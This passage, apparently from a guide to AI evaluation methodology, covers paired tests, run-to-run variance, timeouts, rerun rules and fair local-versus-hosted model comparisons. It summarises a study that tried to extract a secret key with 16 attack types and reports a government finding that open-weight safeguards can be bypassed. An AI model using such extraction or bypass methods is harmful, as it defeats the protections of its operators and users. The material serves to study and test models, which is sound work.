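| Failed under the usual limit | 12 | 38 |

The score rises from 50 to 59. The 85 tasks with the same outcome both times say nothing about the direction of any effect, so McNemar's test uses only the 15 that changed. If headroom made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of 3 or fewer heads in 15 tosses is

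(1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 576 / 32,768 = 0.0176.

The evaluator doubles this probability because an equally lopsided result in the other direction would have been just as surprising, which gives a p-value of about 0.035. A standard test that ignored the pairing and compared 50 out of 100 with 59 out of 100 would give about 0.20. Pairing helps because it removes differences in difficulty between tasks. The size of the effect is still uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 16 points.

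A result from Panthi and colleagues shows how much the changes in the other direction matter. They tested whether a blank line before the casual remark would stop models from including it in the edited text. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 5 of 300 examples included the remark only without the blank line, and 14 included it only with the blank line. The net difference is 9 examples, the same as the 9 tasks above, but it comes from 19 changes instead of 15, so the p-value is 0.064. The larger number of examples does not lower the p-value, because the other 281 had the same outcome both times.

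The same study compared 20 models and corrected its p-values for the number of tests. Without a correction, an evaluator who tests 20 models for an effect that does not exist should expect about one p-value below 0.05.

Panthi and colleagues drop a pair if either reply is empty, cut off or the result of an error. This is reasonable in a study of editing, where such replies are a nuisance. In a test of resource limits, it would remove the cut-off replies, which are the effect the evaluator wants to measure. If a low cap cuts off 12 answers that the model completes under a higher cap, dropping those pairs removes that difference from the results.

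Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so treating five runs of 100 tasks as 500 independent pairs would make the p-value too small. It is better to calculate the average difference for each task and then compare tasks. Jamil and Schmitt follow this principle when they calculate confidence intervals. They draw 5,000 random samples of whole scenarios, keeping all the turns and all the models' replies for each scenario together.

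### Variation between identical runs

An agent's results vary a good deal even when nothing about the test changes. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They ran all 12 combinations of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 runs.

Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B at temperature zero, for example, scored from 19.8% to 25.2% with one of the agent programs. An evaluator who ran it once under each of two memory limits could easily have found a 3-point difference that wasn't caused by memory. The 2-point rise that Anthropic found between strict limits and three times the recommended resources is smaller than the spread in any of the 12 combinations.

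Setting the temperature to zero, which evaluators may do to make results repeatable, did not remove the variation, either in the models the researchers ran locally or in one they used through its developer's service. It also lowered the score of DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for programming, from 31.4% of problems solved at its recommended temperature to 20.4%.

The standard deviation between runs was about 1.5 points in many of the combinations, or 7.5 tasks out of 500. If the tasks vary independently, about 22% of them would change outcome between two identical runs. Fifteen changes in 100 tasks, as in the headroom example, is therefore not unusual for an agent. The evidence that headroom matters is that 12 of the changes went in one direction and only 3 in the other.

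An evaluator can use the same standard deviation to estimate roughly how many runs a comparison needs. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level requires about four runs of the full benchmark under each limit. Detecting a difference of 2 points takes about nine runs, and 1 point takes about 35. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend doing this kind of calculation before an experiment and running each task several times.

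More runs do not help with a disturbance that affects every run in one condition. If all the runs with the low memory limit take place on a busy afternoon and all the runs with headroom take place at night, the conditions differ in the provider's speed as well as in memory. Alternating between the two conditions, task by task, spreads such disturbances over both.

### Bounds for unresolved runs

Sometimes the evaluator cannot repeat the runs that reached a limit, because the money has run out or the provider has withdrawn the model. The report can still state what the missing outcomes could have been. Suppose a model receives 200 harmful requests, refuses 120, obeys 30 and times out on 50.

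| Treatment of the 50 timeouts | Calculation | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 30 / 200 | 15% |
| Drop | 30 / 150 | 20% |
| Count as compliance | 80 / 200 | 40% |

Apart from sampling error, the rate without timeouts would lie between 15% and 40%. Using the 20% figure also requires assuming that the 50 unresolved requests would have divided in the same way as the rest. That assumption is probably too favourable to the model, because refusals tend to be short.

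Partial transcripts can narrow the range. If 20 of the 50 unfinished replies already contain harmful instructions, they count as compliance regardless of how they would have ended, and the lower bound rises to 25%. If another 10 contain a complete refusal from before the server stalled, the upper bound falls to 35%.

Bounds also help decide whether two models can be ranked. A second model that complied with 60 of the 200 requests and never timed out has a rate of 30%. This falls inside the first model's range even after the transcripts have narrowed it, so the data do not establish which model is safer. If the second model had complied with 100 requests, the first model would have been safer regardless of how its timed-out requests would have ended.

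With many unresolved runs, the range can become too wide to be useful. Liu and colleagues report a score of 15.4% for Qwen3.5-9B in the setting where 62.8% of its replies were truncated and counted as unanswered. If the model had finished all of those replies with correct answers, it would have scored about 78%. The true figure is surely far below that, but the 15.4% score is very weak evidence of how well the model reasons about space.

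### Stopped runs as incomplete times

Bounds require no assumption about the unresolved runs. An evaluator willing to make one can treat a stopped run as incomplete information about how long success takes. If an outage ends a run after 20 minutes, the evaluator knows that the agent had not succeeded by then, but not whether it would have succeeded later. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as when a patient leaves a medical study before it ends.

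Suppose an evaluator starts ten runs with a limit of 60 minutes. Two succeed after 10 minutes, and an outage ends four others after 20 minutes. Of the remaining four, two succeed after 40 minutes and two are still working at the limit. The standard calculation, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, goes through the successes in order of time:

- At 10 minutes, 2 of 10 runs succeed, so 80% are still unsolved.
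- At 40 minutes, 2 of the 4 runs still in progress succeed, which halves the unsolved share to 40%.

The estimated success rate within 60 minutes is therefore 60%. Counting the four interrupted runs as failures would give 40%, and dropping them would give 67%. Dropping them overestimates the rate because it ignores that none of them had succeeded in their first 20 minutes.

The estimate assumes that the interrupted runs would have succeeded as often as those that continued. The assumption is plausible for an outage that affects whichever runs are active. It is much less plausible for a memory kill, because the runs that fill the memory are the ones in which the agent chose a memory-intensive approach. It also fails if a provider's safety filter stops a run because the agent is about to do something harmful, since the interruption then depends directly on the outcome the evaluator wants to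 estimate.

A run that ends in a refusal or a wrong answer has finished, so the evaluator has to count it as a competing event, meaning a separate way of ending, and not as censored. An evaluator who treated refusals as censored would be assuming that a model that had just refused might still comply a few minutes later.

No such method provides information about times beyond the longest run. If every run stops at 60 minutes, the data contain no evidence about the success rate at 120 minutes, and the agent may never solve the remaining tasks. If all runs have the same limit and nothing else interrupts them, the estimate is the share of tasks solved by the limit.

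### Rules for reruns and exclusions

Evaluators often rerun or exclude failed attempts, and the rule they use can change the score. In *TraceBench*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2026) tested whether agents can work out which physical property changed in a simulated machine. To measure the agents rather than the reliability of the equipment, they restarted only runs that ended because of an infrastructure failure, such as a model service outage, a platform interruption or a container that failed to start.

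This rule is safest for a container that fails to start, because the fault occurs before the agent has done anything. An outage in the middle of a run is harder to handle because of the bias against long runs mentioned earlier. Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks, taking four hours when it succeeds and giving up after one hour when it fails. If outages occur at random, once every four hours on average, 78% of the one-hour failures finish without interruption but only 37% of the four-hour successes do. Restarting every interrupted run until one finishes would produce a score of about 32% instead of 50%. In a large sample, treating outages as censoring and giving up as a competing event would recover the 50%. Saving the agent's state and resuming after the outage would avoid the problem.

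Jamil and Schmitt also retry only technical failures that they defined in advance, and they never replace a reply because of its content. Their main analysis includes replies that reached the output cap, and they repeat it without those replies. Across the three turns, 97.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's conversations contained an unsafe reply. Without the four conversations that had a cut-off reply, the rate was 97.4%. The check is convincing here because four conversations out of 500 could have moved the rate by at most 0.8 points. If the cap had cut off a quarter of the replies, similar results with and without them would have been weaker evidence, since neither analysis includes the missing text.

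When truncation or an overfull context affects more than 15% of a model's replies in a given setting, Liu and colleagues report the score with a flag, leave it out of the ranking and draw no conclusions from it. This prevents the worst misreadings, such as taking Qwen3.5-9B's 15.4% at face value. But a fixed threshold doesn't account for how close the models' scores are. When shown the ideal route, Qwen3.5-4B scored 40.3% with 12.0% of its replies truncated, and GLM-4.6V-Flash scored 42.7% with none truncated. Both scores count in the ranking, but if Qwen's truncated replies had been as good as its others, it would have scored about 46% and finished ahead. A better rule would compare the share of affected replies with the gap between the models' scores.

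The threshold also affects models with downloadable weights more than proprietary ones. None of the six proprietary models had a truncated reply, so all the marked scores belong to downloadable models that the researchers ran themselves. A reader who skips the marked scores will miss results for the models that people are most likely to run on their own hardware.

Whatever the rule for repeating runs, the evaluator should not choose runs because they failed. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task will score about 75% if every failure gets a second attempt. In runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview with one of the agent programs solved 34.4% of problems per attempt but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. An evaluator who reran every failure up to four times and kept any success would report a score 18.5 points too high. Only 15.5% of the problems were solved in all five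 attempts, so rerunning every success up to four times and keeping any failure would make the score 18.9 points too low.

The same bias can arise when the evaluator repeats only runs with genuine faults, because people tend to look for faults in runs that failed. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks, and a fault affects 20 of 100 runs at random. Five of the 20 pass anyway. Repeating all 20 gives an expected score of 50%. If the evaluator notices the fault only in the 15 failures and repeats those, the expected score is 52.5%, because the other five still count as passes. To avoid this, the evaluator has to search the successful runs for the same fault and repeat the affected ones too.

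## Comparing local and hosted models fairly

An evaluator comparing a local model with a hosted one may want to know which has better weights, which is the better build, or which is the better or safer complete service. One pair of scores is rarely enough to answer all three questions. A company choosing between a subscription and its own machine needs to compare complete services, including their speed, filters and faults. A researcher who claims that one developer trains better models than another needs to compare weights, so any other difference between the two runs is a possible confound.

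### What has to be equal

| Condition | To compare weights | To compare builds of one model | To compare services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Large enough for every task on both sides | Same | As each service supplies it |
| Output cap | High enough that almost no reply reaches it | Same | As supplied |
| Precision | As each developer released the model | The only difference | As supplied |
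| Tools and harness | Same, or the best available for each model | Same | As supplied |
| Retries | Same rule, for technical faults only | Same | As a customer would retry, including the time and cost |
| Input and output filters | None, or the same on both sides | Same | Left on |
| Budget | Same, and generous | Same | The customer's own, in time or money |

Comparing services requires matching only the tasks and the scoring rule. Comparing builds is also manageable, because the evaluator controls both builds. The weights of a closed model are the hardest to compare, because its provider controls the precision, the filters and any hidden system prompt. Unless the provider discloses these details, an outside evaluator can compare an open model's weights only with a closed model's service.

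The choice of harness can affect a comparison even when both models use the same one. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 programming tasks. For a given model, the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. Eight points is only four tasks, so the study could easily have missed smaller differences. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so under a tight token budget the choice of harness could determine whether a model finishes a task.

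### Tokens, seconds and money

Giving both models the same budget can still favour one of them. In this invented example, a hosted model solves a task in 20% of attempts and a local model in 10%, and the evaluator counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The hosted model generates 40,000 tokens per attempt at 200 tokens per second, and its provider charges $5 per million tokens. The local model generates 10,000 tokens per attempt at 25 tokens per second, on a rented machine that costs $3 an hour. A hosted attempt therefore takes 200 seconds and costs $0.20, and a local one takes 400 seconds and costs $0.33.

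| Budget per task | Hosted attempts | Solved by hosted model | Local attempts | Solved by local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens | 5 | 67% | 20 | 88% |
| 2,000 seconds | 10 | 89% | 5 | 41% |
| $2, one local attempt at a time | 10 | 89% | 6 | 47% |
| $2, ten local attempts at a time | 10 | 89% | 60 | 99.8% |

The local model wins with a token budget but loses with a time budget. With a money budget, the winner depends on how fully the evaluator uses the rented machine. The percentages assume that attempts are independent and that running ten at once doesn't slow them down. Real attempts at the same task tend to fail together, so repetition would help less.

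According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the open models in AISI's recent hacking tests are much cheaper to run than closed ones. A test of dangerous abilities that gives both the same number of tokens may therefore understate what an attacker with a fixed sum of money could do with an open model.

### Splitting a 25-point gap

Suppose, again as an invented example, that a hosted closed model solves 70% of a set of tasks. An open model solves 45% on a small local machine, as a 4-bit build with a short context window. The evaluator then rents a larger machine and runs the same open model at full precision with a long context window, and it solves 62%. The gap divides as follows:

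70 − 45 = (70 − 62) + (62 − 45) = 8 + 17

Of the 25-point difference, 17 points come from the set-up and 8 from the model. The full difference still matters to someone who owns only the small machine. A claim about the weights can rest only on the 8 points, and even those may include the effect of something the provider adds, or be due to chance. If each score comes from 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from about −5 to 21 points, although a paired test could narrow it.

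The 17 points combine two changes. To separate them, the evaluator has to run the open model in the two remaining combinations.

| Open model | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit build | 45% | 58% |
| Full precision | 47% | 62% |

Context accounts for 13 points and precision for 4 if the evaluator lengthens the context first, but context accounts for 15 and precision for 2 if the evaluator restores the precision first. The split changes because the two limits interact. With a short context, the model fails many tasks because part of the input is missing, and restoring the precision cannot fix those failures. Averaging the two orders gives 14 points for context and 3 for precision. This is a reasonable convention, but publishing all four scores is more informative.

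The split between set-up and model also depends on which is changed first. Suppose the closed model would score 56% at 4 bits with the short context. The model difference in those conditions would be 11 points, leaving 14 for the set-up. Only the provider could run that test, so an outside evaluator should describe the 8 points as the difference under good conditions.

### Faults in hosted services

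When hosted and local scores differ, a fault on either side may be the cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in a hosted service that overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | When | Models on Anthropic's own service | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers configured for a one-million-token context window | From 5 August; fix on 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Up to 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock; under 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud |
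| A faulty setting gave high probability to unsuitable tokens, such as Thai characters in an English reply | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | None |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration | From 25 or 26 August; reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | None |

The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Later requests from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server, so the fault could have degraded most of one run of an agent that makes dozens of requests and left another run of the same test unaffected. An evaluator would see this as ordinary variation between runs. Someone who ran the same test through Google Cloud would almost certainly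 have avoided the fault.

Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were noisy. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but customers have no direct way to check this.

Software around the weights can also make a hosted model better than its downloadable version. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K2 and also sells access to the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce the official service's tool use with the published weights, on about 4,000 requests. The official service made 1,286 valid tool calls, while the local copy made only 218.

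The low score had three causes, none of them in the weights:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often continued the text of the conversation instead of answering.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the chat template inserted that list into the prompt as text.
- The program that reads tool calls rejected any call whose identifier had an unexpected format, even if the call was otherwise usable.

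After the repairs, which mainly addressed the two prompt errors, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls still failed validation, some because the model called tools that the request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with its Enforcer, which restricts the model to tokens that match an available tool. The remaining shortfall is about as large as the number of invalid calls, so the missing Enforcer probably explains most of it. A comparison of services should include the Enforcer, while a comparison of weights should remove it or give every model an equivalent.

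Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes Kimi K2's performance as inconsistent across providers. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores users reported came from wrong generation settings, but differences between third-party services and the official one were widespread.

Moonshot publishes a set of checks for providers. One tests whether the service enforces settings such as temperature, and others cover images, tool calls and long mathematical answers. The long answers can expose cache errors and compression damage that short tests miss. The tool-call check sends each provider the same prompts and compares the stop reasons and tool calls with those of the official service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. Moonshot has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells the service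 used as the standard, but anyone can repeat most of the checks, and the vLLM case shows that they detect real faults.

### Several models under one name

Evaluators often cannot tell from a paper which version of a model was tested. In the survey by Evertz and colleagues, 53 of 72 papers on language models and security lacked the details needed to identify the model, and another 9 lacked some of them. None of the 62 discussed the problem.

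Evertz and colleagues tested how much such details matter by giving each model a secret key and telling it to keep the key secret. They made about 1,000 attempts to extract the key, using 16 types of attack. The older of two dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts, and the newer one in 16.1%. Three versions of GPT-4o all stayed at or below about 1%. Two papers that used the same attacks and named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could therefore have reported success rates that differed by more than a factor of three.

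The researchers also tested open models at different levels of compression.

| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

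Evertz and colleagues conclude that strong compression seems to make models more vulnerable, but Llama 2 under Ollama was least vulnerable at 2 bits. The source of the build often mattered more than the number of bits. TheBloke, which the paper calls an inference engine, is a Hugging Face account that publishes compressed builds. With TheBloke's builds, CodeLlama revealed the key in 63.3% of attempts at 8 bits and 19.4% uncompressed. Rounding errors at 8 bits are very small, so a different chat template or other software is a more likely explanation than compression.

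### Testing what a provider serves

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to test from the replies alone whether a provider serves the published weights. The evaluator collects replies to the same prompts from the provider and from a local copy, and counts the positions at which two replies have the same character. The distance between the two collections is

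similarity within the local replies + similarity within the hosted replies − 2 × similarity between local and hosted replies,

where each similarity is an average over pairs. If both collections come from the same model with the same settings, all three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero.

In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints, each serving a Llama model from one provider. They used about ten replies per prompt, and no test cost more than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed detectably from Meta's weights at both precisions the researchers accepted. All four of Perplexity's endpoints differed, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine providers disclosed a change that could alter replies. One was Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper declares that Liang co-founded the company.

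A detectable difference does not necessarily make a model worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. The results are also two years old, so they are weak evidence about these providers today.

Later work looks for providers that substitute a cheaper model in only part of their traffic. As *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) points out, this can result from misconfiguration or cost control as well as from deliberate misrepresentation. The difficulty is that honest providers also differ from each other. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this in three steps:

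1. Score how surprising each reply is to a local copy of the stated model. The score is the reply's total surprise minus the expected surprise, divided by the standard deviation.
2. Find the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch are centred on zero. This absorbs changes that affect every reply, such as a different default temperature.
3. Count the replies that still score above 3, and compare the count with the highest that honest settings normally produce.

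For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the test flags a provider if more than 7 of 200 replies score above 3. If a provider substitutes another model in 10% of its traffic, about 20 of the 200 replies would come from that model, and enough of them would have to score above 3 to bring the total above 7.

On 26 ordinary endpoints, the method wrongly flagged each provider in at most 6.9% of simulated tests. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test condition, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. It was weakest when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one condition, with long replies from the developer's own platform, it detected that substitution at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the replies came from the older model.

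Some side results matter even more for comparing local and hosted models. The developer's own service applies a penalty that discourages repeated words. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of the list of honest settings, their test wrongly flagged that service 27% of the time on short replies. A provider that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of tests with short replies and 99% with long ones. *AgentProv* (2026) warns of the same kind of false positive and proposes comparing which tools a model chooses instead of its wording.

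Passing such a test doesn't show which build a provider uses, either. All three Qwen endpoints that advertised 4-bit weights passed almost every time. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin on companies that resell access to models, and it likewise warns that a pass applies only to the samples tested. An evaluator who needs to know the precision still has to ask the provider.

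### Filters and the safety of weights

A provider's filters can make a hosted service look safer than the model behind it. In this invented example, two models receive the same 100 harmful requests.

| | Refused by the model | Blocked by a filter | Harmful replies that reach the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Local model without a filter | 80 | 0 | 20 |

For a buyer, the hosted service is safer because its users receive half as many harmful replies. The buyer pays for the filter too, so a test without it would measure a product that nobody can buy. The buyer should also test harmless requests, since a filter that blocks many of them makes a poor product.

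The local model refused 80 requests by itself and the hosted model only 60, so the results don't show that the hosted model's developer trained it better to refuse. If the provider reports filtered replies separately from refusals, the evaluator can publish both figures. Otherwise, a harmful-reply rate of 10% measures the service as a whole, including its filter, and the evaluator cannot tell how much of it comes from training.

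Neither figure measures what a determined attacker could do with downloaded weights. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, and found that its safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models used for comparison. CAISI adds that people who run the weights themselves can get around the safeguards, however well these resist adversarial prompts.

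A provider's filter can make a hosted model look less capable than it is. If the filter blocks 10 of 100 hacking exercises, a model that could solve all of them scores at most 90%. An evaluator who wants to know what the model can do without the filter has to either ask the provider to switch it off or count the blocked tasks as unresolved rather than failed.

### Official tests of open models

Government evaluators face the same choices. In September 2025, CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* lists the American models as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST announced that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The US Commerce Secretary presented the result as proof that American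 AI dominates, so readers have good reason to examine the set-up closely.

CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's hosted service. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 echoed misleading Chinese government claims in 5% of English replies and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. A filter on DeepSeek's service cannot explain this pattern, so it must come from the weights or from CAISI's own set-up.

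Running the DeepSeek models without their developer's service also makes the security comparison harder to interpret, because GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only as hosted services, with whatever protections their providers apply. The comparison is fair for a company that would use each model the way it was tested. For a claim about training, gpt-oss is a better reference than GPT-5 or Opus 4, because its weights can also be downloaded.

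CAISI disclosed more about the conditions of its later test of DeepSeek V4, which took place in April 2026 according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI ran the model on large data-centre graphics cards with the context length, output cap and other settings that DeepSeek recommends. To rule out errors in its set-up, it first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It also named the agent program and gave the budget for each benchmark, either 500,000 or 1 million "weighted tokens", a unit defined in its earlier DeepSeek evaluation.

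Reproducing a published score is a strong check, because a developer has a strong incentive to report its model at its best. But GPQA-Diamond has no tool calls, so a fault like the one in the Kimi K2 case could invalidate the agent tests without affecting that score. For agent tests, it would be safer to reproduce a tool-use score as well.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models overall. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found a smaller gap in hacking ability. It matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The two estimates don't conflict, since CAISI combined several fields and AISI tested only hacking.

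Expressing open models' lag behind closed models in months can make a small set-up error look large. If the best closed score on a test rises by 3 points a month, a serving fault that lowers an open model's score by 6 points adds two months to its apparent lag. Filters on the closed models would make the lag look shorter. An evaluator should check that the serving conditions and budgets stayed the same before reading a year-to-year change in the lag as progress by open models.

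### What a comparison should disclose

Evertz and colleagues recommend publishing the exact model version, the means and date of access, the precision, the generation settings and the frequency of truncation. A comparison of local and hosted models needs a few more details. Where a provider keeps one of them secret, the evaluator should write "unknown" instead of leaving it out. The minimum is:

- whether the claim concerns weights, builds or complete services;
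- the dated version of each hosted model, the platform and the dates of the test;
- the repository, the exact revision and the precision of each local build, including the precision of its KV cache;
- the serving software and its version, the chat template and the hardware;
- the context window actually in force, the output cap, the temperature and other generation settings;
- the harness and its version, the tools, the system prompt and the rule for retries;
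- the filters on each side, and whether the evaluator could switch them off;
- the budget in tokens, seconds or money, with the average use of all three for each model;
- the number of runs that ended in a normal answer, a refusal, a filter, a truncation, a timeout or an equipment fault;
- the published score that the evaluator reproduced to check the local set-up, or a statement that there was none.
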